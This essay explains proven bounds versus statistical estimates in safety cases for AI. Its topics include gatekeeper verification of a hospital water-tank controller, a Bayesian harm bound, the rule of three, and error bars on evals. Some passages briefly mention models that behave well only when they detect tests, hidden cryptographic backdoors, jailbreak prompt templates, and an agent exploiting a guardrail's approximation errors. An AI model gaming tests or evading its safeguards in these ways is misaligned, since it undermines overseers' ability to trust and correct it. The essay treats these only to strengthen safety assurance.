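# Proven Bounds and Informative Estimates in AI Safety Cases

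## What a bound says, what an estimate says, and when a bound is empty

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models write them too. The evidence could include test results, mathematical proofs and expert judgement, and much of it is numerical.

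A number in a safety case can be a bound or an estimate. A bound is a proven limit on a quantity, given stated assumptions. An estimate is a best guess at the quantity, and the true value may be higher or lower. For large neural networks, the bounds that people can prove are often too loose to be informative, while an informative estimate may be wrong. Researchers disagree about which to build on.

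### One claim, three numbers

A developer might tell a regulator that its model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one request in a million. If the model receives 100 million requests a day, the claim implies fewer than 100 dangerous answers a day.

The developer could offer a proof that the rate of dangerous answers is at most 100%. That is true of every model, including one trained to do harm, so the regulator can conclude nothing from it. A proof that the rate is at most 5% does rule out a model that answers one request in ten dangerously. But the model could still give 5 million dangerous answers a day, 50,000 times the allowance, so a regulator with only this proof could not accept the claim. Nor could the regulator conclude that the model is dangerous, since the true rate might be zero.

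Now suppose the developer instead offers an estimate of about one in ten million. That would mean ten dangerous answers a day, well inside the allowance. The claim holds if the true rate is less than ten times the estimate, so the regulator has to ask how far off the estimation method has been on similar models.

All of this assumes that there is a requirement to compare the number with. Buhl and colleagues give the example that a system must have less than a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), frontier developers' acceptance criteria are usually capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds stand in for risk without specifying how likely or how severe the harm would be, so a failure rate can't be checked against them, whether it is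 5% or one in ten million.

### What the claim leaves open

"Dangerous answer" needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A written rule that graders can apply may be enough for a test, but a proof needs a mathematical specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues favour proofs, but they concede in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such specifications are hard to write, because proving that a system never causes harm to a human requires formal definitions of harm and causation.

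"One request in a million" is also an average-case statement, because the rate depends on which requests arrive and how often. A worst-case statement covers every request in some set, however rare, for example "no request under 1,000 words gets a dangerous answer". The difference matters most when someone is trying to break the system. A low rate over ordinary traffic gives little assurance if an attacker can search for the exceptions.

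An average can also go out of date through distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that passes a long road test, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The test result was correct, but it describes driving conditions that have since changed.

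Many bounds come with a confidence level too. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalization bound, which limits how badly a trained model does on new data from the same source as its training data, in roughly this form:

true error ≤ measured error + ε(n, δ), with probability at least 1 − δ

Here n is the number of examples, ε is a margin that depends on n and δ, and δ is the chance that the sample is misleading. Setting δ to 0.05 gives 95% confidence, which means that if the developer repeatedly drew fresh samples, the computed limit would fall below the true error at most one time in twenty. The statement "at most one in a million, with 95% confidence" therefore contains two different probabilities. The one in a million describes the model, and the 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit.

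A method is sound if its stated limits are never wrong as long as its assumptions hold. (If a bound has a confidence level, the allowance for bad luck is part of the stated limit.) A sound method is not necessarily useful. For example, a program that always printed "at most 100%" would be sound. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes its certificates as "sound always, but only as tight as the verifier allows". The verifier is the program that computes the limit. A bound can therefore improve because the verifier computes a tighter limit for the same model, so a drop in the bound alone does not show that the model is better.

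### Vacuous, or too loose for the decision

A vacuous bound is true but rules nothing out, like the 100% bound above. The 5% bound rules something out, but it is too loose for the decision because it is weaker than the requirement. Machine learning papers tend to report whether a bound is vacuous because that depends only on the number, while whether it is too loose also depends on the decision being made.

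Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, scored the two separately. In simulations, a simple classifier sorted points into two equally common classes, so coin-flipping would be wrong half the time. Gorriz counted how often each bound on the classifier's error was below 1, and how often it was below 0.5, which would show that the classifier beats coin-flipping. One of the bounds accounts for the classifier being trained on the same data used to count its errors. It averaged 1.000 with 200 examples or fewer, 0.827 with 500, 0.669 with 1,000 and 0.441 with 5,000, while the true error stayed at about 0.22. As the number of examples grew, the same method on the same task gave a vacuous bound, then a non-vacuous one that couldn't show that the classifier beat coin-flipping, and then one that could. If the requirement had been an error below 0.3, even 5,000 examples would have been too few.

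A simpler bound in the same simulations reached 0.381 with only 50 examples. It is tighter because its underlying inequality assumes that the classifier was chosen before anyone saw the data, which was not true here. The bound still held about as often as its confidence level required, but Gorriz learned this from the simulations, not from the proof.

The gap can be large on real networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, proved that networks with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16–22% when recognising handwritten digits. This was surprising because earlier bounds for such networks had been vacuous. But a test set of examples held out of training gave a limit of about 3% for the same networks.

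Treating "non-vacuous" as "good enough" can seriously undermine a safety argument. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes computing a generalization bound for a language model that a developer has adapted with further training, and calling the adaptation "certified safe" if the bound is below 1. For three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 model, the bounds were between 0.82 and 0.92. Even the lowest of these rules out very little, since a bound of 1 rules out nothing. The bound also concerns how well the training carries over to new text, not whether the model's answers do harm.

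Estimates can similarly mislead when people compare them with a threshold and ignore the margin of error. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the organisation's threshold is 0.25. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how much testing produced the estimate. Suppose the score is a failure rate over 100 independent tests. A standard margin at 95% confidence is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which is 0.12 when δ = 0.05 and n = 100. The upper limit is then 0.30, which is above the threshold. With the same failure rate over 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.04 and the upper limit is 0.22, so the system passes.

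### Why worst-case reasoning loosens

If we add 256 numbers, each with an error of 0.01 either up or down, the total error is at most 2.56, which happens when every error points the same way. So 2.56 is a sound bound. If the signs are independent, and up is as likely as down, most of the error cancels and the typical total is √256 × 0.01 = 0.16. The worst case is 16 times larger, but under these assumptions the chance that all 256 signs agree is less than one in 10⁷⁶.

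Assuming independent signs can support a bound as well as an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent quantities, implies that the total has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 0.87 in magnitude. That is a third of the worst case, and the advantage grows with the number of errors. For a million errors of the same size, the worst case is 10,000 and the one-in-a-million limit is about 54.

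Computer arithmetic is similar, because a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The classical bound on the rounding error in a sum of n products grows in proportion to n. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved that if the rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, a bound that grows with about √n holds with high probability. They also showed that in a low-precision 16-bit number format, the classical bound cannot guarantee a single correct digit once the sum has 1,000 terms or more, although the error they measured was only around 1%.

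A neural network repeats this layer after layer. Suppose each layer adds up 256 incoming errors and then divides the sum by 16, which keeps the typical error at 0.01. The worst case still grows 16-fold per layer. After four layers it is about 655, which is 16⁴, or about 65,000, times the typical error.

That bound is true, but most networks could never reach it. The errors that leave a layer all come from the same incoming errors, and a pattern of signs that maximizes the error in one unit will generally not do so in the other 255. A layer-by-layer calculation loses this information because it passes on only the largest possible size of each error. A more careful proof could keep track of it, but would be longer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, sees this as the basic problem with proofs about networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations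 and surprise accounting*, a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even those incidental to what the network does, and each such interaction adds a worst-case error term. In proofs about a small network that picks the largest of several numbers, the best bound is looser when the proof is shorter.

The smaller figure isn't always safe to use because 0.16 depends on the errors having independent, balanced signs. The 2.56 figure doesn't need that assumption, only that no single error is larger than 0.01. Higham and Mary found ordinary calculations in which the extra assumption fails. When they summed 100 million products of non-negative numbers, the running total eventually became so large that adding another product often left it unchanged. From about the millionth term, the errors were mostly in one direction, and the total error exceeded the √n limit. The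 worst-case limit can also fail when its own assumptions don't hold. It failed for 25 of 1,164 matrices from real applications because the calculations produced many numbers too small for the format to represent properly, which the standard analysis doesn't account for.

### Four views, and the methods that mix them

Dalrymple and colleagues want proven guarantees, in which a verifier shows that the system meets its specification relative to a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings). Advocates of statistical testing would run the system on many inputs and infer how often it fails. ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, and wants estimates derived from a network's internals. These estimates assume there is no hidden structure until someone points it out, and they remain open to revision. Safety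 engineers rely on the structured argument as a whole, with proofs, tests and judgement as evidence, and look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step.

In practice these views overlap. When no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee, provided that the estimate converges as computing power grows. To get around the looseness of bounds on deep networks, Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler stand-in model for which a tight bound exists. They measure how often it disagrees with the real network on fresh unlabelled examples, then add a limit on the disagreement to the stand-in's bound. The sum is a high-confidence bound on the real network, though much of it comes from measurement.

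Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, offers both kinds of reasoning in one tool. It checks GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic for AI models on graphics processors, by working out how much rounding error a correct kernel could produce on a given input. One mode uses worst-case limits throughout. The other assumes that each rounding error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, which gives tighter √n limits. In the main tests, the tool raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two processors. On one of them, it caught 116 of 124 deliberately planted faults, while fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. But a processor that repeats a calculation on the same input makes the same rounding errors each time, so the probability in Shi's theorem describes a model of rounding, not the hardware. The evidence that the model is close enough comes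 from the test runs.

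## The case for proven guarantees

A test that produces a dangerous answer proves that the model can give one, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Dalrymple and colleagues base much of their case for guarantees on this asymmetry. They note that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and cryptographic techniques can make backdoors extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

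More testing helps less when attackers are better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. It also helps little if the model behaves well only when it detects features unique to tests, since a thousand clean results are then hardly more reassuring than ten. A proof that covers every input avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on which inputs anyone tried. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that careful testing can support a numerical safety claim, but they expect it to be insufficient for systems that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and over long periods in which AI changes the conditions it works in.

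Advocates of proven guarantees also cite the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add safety margins rather than prove that a bridge will stand.

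### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose a hospital has a water tank, and a neural network decides each minute whether to run the pump, to use electricity when it is cheap. The network is too complicated for anyone to analyse. A simple program called a gatekeeper sits between the network and the pump and can overrule the network.

The specification requires the water level to stay between 20 and 100 cm. Below 20 cm the taps run dry, and above 100 cm the tank overflows.

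In the world model, the pump raises the level by 5 cm per minute, and the hospital's use lowers it by 0 to 3 cm per minute. The model does not predict the exact amount the hospital uses. So the level rises by 2 to 5 cm in a minute with the pump on, and falls by 0 to 3 cm with the pump off. The sensor is accurate to within 2 cm.

The gatekeeper forces the pump off if the sensor reads 90 cm or more, and on if it reads less than 30 cm. For readings in between, the network controls the pump.

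The verifier has to show that these rules are enough. If the pump is running, the reading was below 90 cm, so the true level was below 92 cm and ends the minute below 97 cm. If the pump is off, the reading was at least 30 cm, so the true level was at least 28 cm and ends the minute at 25 cm or more. The level never falls while the pump is running and never rises while it is off. A tank that starts between 25 and 97 cm is therefore still in that range a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that.

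This proof doesn't require examining the inside of the network, and it would hold even if the network were optimized to flood the building, because the network can affect the tank only through the pump. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore let developers build the main AI in any way, interpretable or not, as long as its outputs have to pass the verifier. In their formal version, a specification ψ assigns each policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and world model m a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the level stays within its limits. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

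They model the world instead of the AI because the world may be simpler. The rules of chess, for instance, are much shorter than a program that plays chess well. They say that whether the world is simpler is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ between domains. A tank is clearly an easy case.

### How a world model can be inexact and still sound

The tank's world model is deliberately pessimistic. It allows for the hospital drawing 3 cm every minute all night, which will probably never happen. It also gives a range of possible demand without probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, so the proof must cover every pattern of demand within that range. The model is inexact, but the proof holds as long as the real demand, pump and sensor stay within the stated limits.

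A model that fixed demand at an average of 1.5 cm would be more accurate in most minutes, but less safe. Even with a perfect sensor, it would let the verifier approve a gatekeeper that left the pump off when the level was 21.5 cm. One minute of heavy use would then lower the level to 18.5 cm.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people the same way. The world model would list the ways a person might behave, without predicting which they will choose, and the verifier would check them all.

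Overly pessimistic assumptions make the guarantee empty. If the engineers don't trust the 3 cm figure and allow for 8 cm, they have to assume that the level could fall by 3 cm a minute even with the pump on. A tank at 95 cm could then reach its lower limit in 25 minutes, whatever the controller did. The verifier would have to reject every gatekeeper, including ones that would have run the tank without trouble for decades. The best lower bound anyone could prove for the level over a whole day would be zero, which is true of any tank.

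The engineers could measure demand and narrow the range, or shorten the period the guarantee covers. If the level starts at 60 cm, it can't leave the permitted range within five minutes, even under the 8 cm model, because it falls by at most 40 cm and rises by at most 25 cm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying AI systems for limited periods like this, with a switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next period.

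Short periods also limit the damage from a wrong world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that its guarantee holds in the real world. Suppose the chance that demand exceeds 3 cm is at most one in a million each minute. The proof then justifies 99.86% confidence over a day but only 59% over a year, even though the proof is correct.

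### A scale from testing to proof

It is easy to read the proposal as a demand for proofs of zero risk, but the position is broader. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | An engineer's opinion |
| 1–2 | Ad hoc tests, then a standard set of tests | Trying out some patterns of demand |
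| 3–5 | Randomised tests, then automated searches for failures, which at level 5 also use the system's internal states | A program that hunts for patterns that empty the tank |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever, starting at level 7 with the likeliest failures | The same hunt, with no pattern permanently left out |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time | Knowing after an hour how much is left to check |
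| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero | A computer's proof, too long to read |
| 10 | The same, with a proof that people can read and check | The argument given above |

A yes-or-no proof is thus a special case of a bound on a probability, with the bound at zero. The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system admits the converging estimates of levels 6 and 7, but its discussion of verifiers requires level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The difference matters to a regulator because an estimate that will eventually converge may understate the risk today, and without a convergence rate nobody can tell how far off it is. So the broad version of the proposal is easier to carry out partly because it counts some estimates as guarantees.

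There are similar scales for the other two components. World models range from trained black-box simulators, through models fully audited by experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. A level 10 proof about a black-box simulator would still depend on the simulator, so a high score on one scale can't make up for a low score on another. The paper's examples vary just as widely. One is translating a program into another programming language, where the main requirement is that both versions do the same thing. Another is an AI that designs geoengineering schemes, which would need a trustworthy climate model.

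### A bound on harm when the right theory is unknown

In many settings, nobody knows which world model is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound for this situation. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. Averaging the members' predictions of harm is risky because the others may outvote the correct member. Following the most pessimistic member is safe because the highest prediction of harm is at least as high as the correct one. But if the committee is large, some member will probably predict harm from every action, so the method has to drop implausible theories without dropping the correct one.

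Bayesian updating gives each theory a prior weight, then raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicted the observations. The result is the theory's posterior weight. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the correct theory eventually dominates. Bengio and colleagues prove that from some point on, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes, and the data from an agent that learns as it acts are not independent.

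Without independence, they show that the correct theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, with probability at least 1 − δ. This implies a simple bound:

true probability of harm ≤ highest value of (posterior weight × predicted harm) ÷ (δ × prior weight of the correct theory)

With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, the division multiplies the first term by 20,480. The bound then exceeds 100% unless that term is tiny, and the paper acknowledges that it can be worse than the trivial bound.

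The stronger version ranks the theories by posterior weight and shortlists each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the correct theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the correct theory stays on the shortlist at all times. While it is there, the most pessimistic prediction on the shortlist is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

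Suppose the hospital has no gatekeeper, and the network outputs a plan to leave the pump off overnight. The theory that demand will be normal has 90% of the weight and implies a 0.1% chance that the taps run dry. The theory that cleaners will use water at night has 9% of the weight and implies a 2% chance. The theory that a pipe is leaking has 1% of the weight and implies a 60% chance. If α is 0.05, the leak theory is too implausible for the shortlist and the limit is 2%. Lowering α to 0.005 keeps the leak theory on the shortlist and raises the limit to 60%. A hospital that tolerated a 5% risk would accept the plan at the higher α and reject it at the lower one, on the same evidence.

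Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions, whose rewards depended on which of 1,024 hidden settings applied. The agent favoured actions with high expected rewards, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave roughly the same results as averaging the theories, a method without such a guarantee.

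For the theorem to give 95% confidence in this game, α would have to be below about one in 20,000. At values that low, the guardrail would probably reject nearly everything. A limit on the risk of each action also allows a much higher risk over a whole game. A comparison guardrail that used the true setting still allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% risk. Over 25 such actions, the chance of at least one explosion could reach 93%.

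The game was also a favourable case, since the true setting was always among the 1,024 candidates. In the real world, the bound requires that someone has given the correct theory a nonzero prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft critique, argues that this is circular, because checking the condition would require already knowing that the world model is adequate. The critique also claims that there is no fallback if the correct theory is missing. This is slightly overstated, because with independent data the weight then shifts to the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can fit the data best overall and still be badly wrong about a rare harm, so this fallback adds little support to a safety case.

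Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They also expect to approximate the posterior weights with neural networks, because exact calculation is impractical. They ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit the approximation errors. The theorem assumes exact weights, so a safety case that used it would need separate evidence about the errors in the approximated ones.

### Objections and replies

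Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for randomised software testing, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the weights of even a small language model with a few billion parameters are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI largely agree, but reply that the proof should cover what the AI's outputs do in the world model, as in the tank example, rather than the weights.

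That is a good reply when the AI acts through a narrow channel like a pump switch. A chatbot acts through text, and the harm depends on what readers do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how hard it would be to formalise a rule against harmful advice, and defenders of the approach have since conceded that chatbots are not a promising use of it. The approach therefore leaves out one of the main products that AI developers need safety arguments for.

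Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time directly on threat modelling, working out what could go wrong and why. Other sceptics point to how little existing proofs cover. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. This ruled out certain bugs in the code but guaranteed nothing about the landing.

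Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out the complicated plans that would make it dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second reply is less convincing because it suggests only that the AI would have an accurate model in some form, while a safety case needs one that people can audit. The paper concedes that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

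A further reply is to monitor the system in use and switch to a backup if the observations don't fit the world model. This is compatible with having a guarantee, though critics see it as an admission that there never was one. The guarantee was always conditional, and a monitor can check some of its conditions. A meter on the hospital's outlet pipe would show when demand had passed 3 cm per minute and the proof no longer applied. The backup must still be able to make things safe at that point, which is harder for a moving car than for a water tank.

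The dispute over DNA synthesis machines is partly about what is being proposed. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a related proposal to make such machines prove that their products are safe for humans, and compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders answer that they only want a machine that provably makes nothing but sequences on an approved list. Biosafety experts would choose the list, and no proof would cover their judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, but they also propose an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a conservative limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strong against this second idea.

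Defenders have suggested a pessimistic model for this case too, which would reject any viral sequence whose proteins might help the virus enter a human cell. This rule doesn't require simulating a whole body, but it would block some useful gene therapies and miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin.

Sceptics also ask how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Defenders propose cryptographic authentication and tamper-evident hardware. Nora Ammann, who directs a British government programme in this area, still treats the question as open in the programme's plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

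There is less disagreement about using AI to write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes it but doesn't think it can replace work on making AI systems safe. Conventional software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and a few lines of code that carry out an AI tool's recommendations can turn it into an agent. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution either, and call for a portfolio of approaches.

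### What cheap proofs change

The labour of proof used to be a strong practical objection to requiring proven guarantees. Researchers had verified seL4, a small operating system kernel, and a US military research programme showed that components like it could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. In 2026, AI agents can write long machine-checked proofs quickly and cheaply, which removes much of this obstacle. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check it.

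The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. An AI could prove the tank safe in seconds, but the proof would not reveal that the hospital is about to open a new wing and use more water. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit these most carefully. AI can help to draft them and look for counterexamples, but a person has to decide whether 20 cm is the right limit, and evidence about the hospital has to support the assumed 3 cm.

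Making long proofs easier to produce removes only some of the looseness in worst-case bounds. Bounds on neural networks should tighten, though large networks may still have too many interactions to track. No proof can establish a bound below the true worst case. If the world model allows a demand of 8 cm, or if a network does fail on a few rare inputs, the bound has to allow for that, however good the prover is.

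The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed guaranteed safe AI with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with David Dalrymple as director. The programme originally aimed to run frontier AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials, in order to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it was changing direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. It moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

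One project from the earlier phase illustrates the work that provers can't do. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from mid-2026.

In December 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under stated assumptions about the attacker. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA still hopes to extend its methods to physical systems. ARIA attributes its shift to software security to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure of the guarantees. However, this is the area where specifications and world models are easiest to write, and where sceptics always expected formal verification to be most useful. The funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system,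 since an attacker may find a route that the proof's assumptions don't cover.

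## The case for statistical testing, and how small a risk it can show

Like red teaming, statistical testing examines the real system rather than a mathematical model of it, but it also yields a failure rate. Testers run the finished system on many inputs like those it will receive in use and count how often it fails. They don't need to know how the system works or why it fails, so they can count failures caused by the network's training, a bug in the surrounding software or something nobody had thought of.

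A regulator can compare the resulting failure rate directly with a requirement, which helps when experts disagree about other evidence. In the early 1990s, the software in the main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how industry experts knew how the developers had written and checked the software, but could not agree that this justified the figure. Regulators approved the system after a review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup. Engineers later tested the software on demands representative of real operation, and the results supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

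### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. Testers draw n inputs independently from the same conditions, and the system passes every test. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p grows. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

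For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a system handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without an intervention, so the test gives 63% confidence in the claim. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive 3 million miles without an intervention.

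If the system fails some of the tests, the limit is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would happen only one time in twenty. This is called a binomial bound. With 5 failures in 10,000 trials, the measured rate is 0.05% and the limit is about 0.11%. With 100 failures, the measured rate is 1% and the limit is about 1.18%. The all-purpose margin √(ln(1/δ)/2n) is much looser, at 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 trials, because it has to cover failure rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance. For a run with no failures, it gives a limit of 1.2%, while the rule of three gives 0.03%.

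A held-out test set therefore yields a proven and usually tight bound, which is why it gave a much lower limit than the generalization bounds did for Dziugaite and Roy's digit-recognition networks. The proof is only a few lines long because it does not depend on anything inside the network.

Its assumptions are all about the test. The inputs must be independent draws from the conditions of use, and the developer must not have trained or tuned the system on them. A developer who fixes the failures and then repeats the same tests learns little from a clean result. The system must stay the same after the test, and the graders must notice every failure. If they miss half of the dangerous answers at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. But if they miss every dangerous answer in Welsh, a clean test puts no limit on how often the model gives dangerous answers in Welsh.

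### Error bars on AI evaluations

Developers usually measure language models with evaluations, or evals, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The questions are a sample of everything the developer might have asked, so some of the score is luck. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explains how to measure that luck with standard statistical methods, using an example of two made-up models taking three popular evals.

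The usual standard error of a score s on n independent questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). HumanEval, one of Miller's three evals, has 164 programming problems. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and a 95% error bar extends about 6 points either way. If one model scores 80% and another 84%, the difference may well be due to chance. Researchers can reduce the noise by comparing the two models question by question, since both answer the same mix of easy and hard problems.

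The formula is misleading if the questions are not independent. Another of the evals, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If the 2,500 answers were independent, the standard error at a score of 80% would be 0.8 points. But if a model that fails a problem in one language fails it in all ten, there are only 250 independent results, and the standard error is 2.5 points. The true standard error is probably between the two.

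Safety tests can have the same problem. Suppose testers write 10,000 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) by filling in 50 templates, and none works. If the prompts count as independent, the limit is 0.03%. If each template either always works or never works, the limit is about 6%, 200 times higher.

More tests don't necessarily solve this. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), confidence based on the assumption that tests are independent becomes increasingly optimistic after a large number of tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) also cites results showing that small departures from independence can matter a lot.

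The standard-error formula is also misleading when a model passes every test, because it gives a failure rate and an error bar of zero however few tests there were. The rule of three instead gives an upper bound of 3% for 100 clean tests and 0.3% for 1,000. So the usual error bars are least reliable for rare failures, which is where they matter most in a safety case.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

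To support the claim that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one request in a million, a developer needs 3 million trials with no dangerous answers. A model that receives 100 million requests a day handles that many in 43 minutes, but grading the answers is harder. If a person spent 30 seconds on each one, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years full-time. An automated grader would be much faster, but it would miss some dangerous answers, so the test could only support a higher limit on their rate.

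The developer can save effort by concentrating on risky requests. If only one request in 1,000 could lead to a dangerous answer, then a rate of one dangerous answer per million requests overall is the same as one per 1,000 risky requests, and 3,000 clean trials on risky requests are enough. This assumes that the developer can tell which requests are risky. A clean test on obvious weapons questions provides no evidence about innocent-looking requests that also produce dangerous answers.

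Aviation is a much harder case. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. The requirement is not excessive, because Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

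Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see a single failure.

Both papers also examine ways around the problem. Developers fix faults as they find them, so they might extrapolate the improvement instead of waiting for a long run without failures. In one program that Butler and Finelli describe, fixing successive bugs reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would require running it for more than 300,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be found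 first, so fixing the remaining ones helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example in which each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything up to about one in 100. Testing can't resolve this uncertainty, because confirming that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. In experiments, separately written programs failed together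 more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

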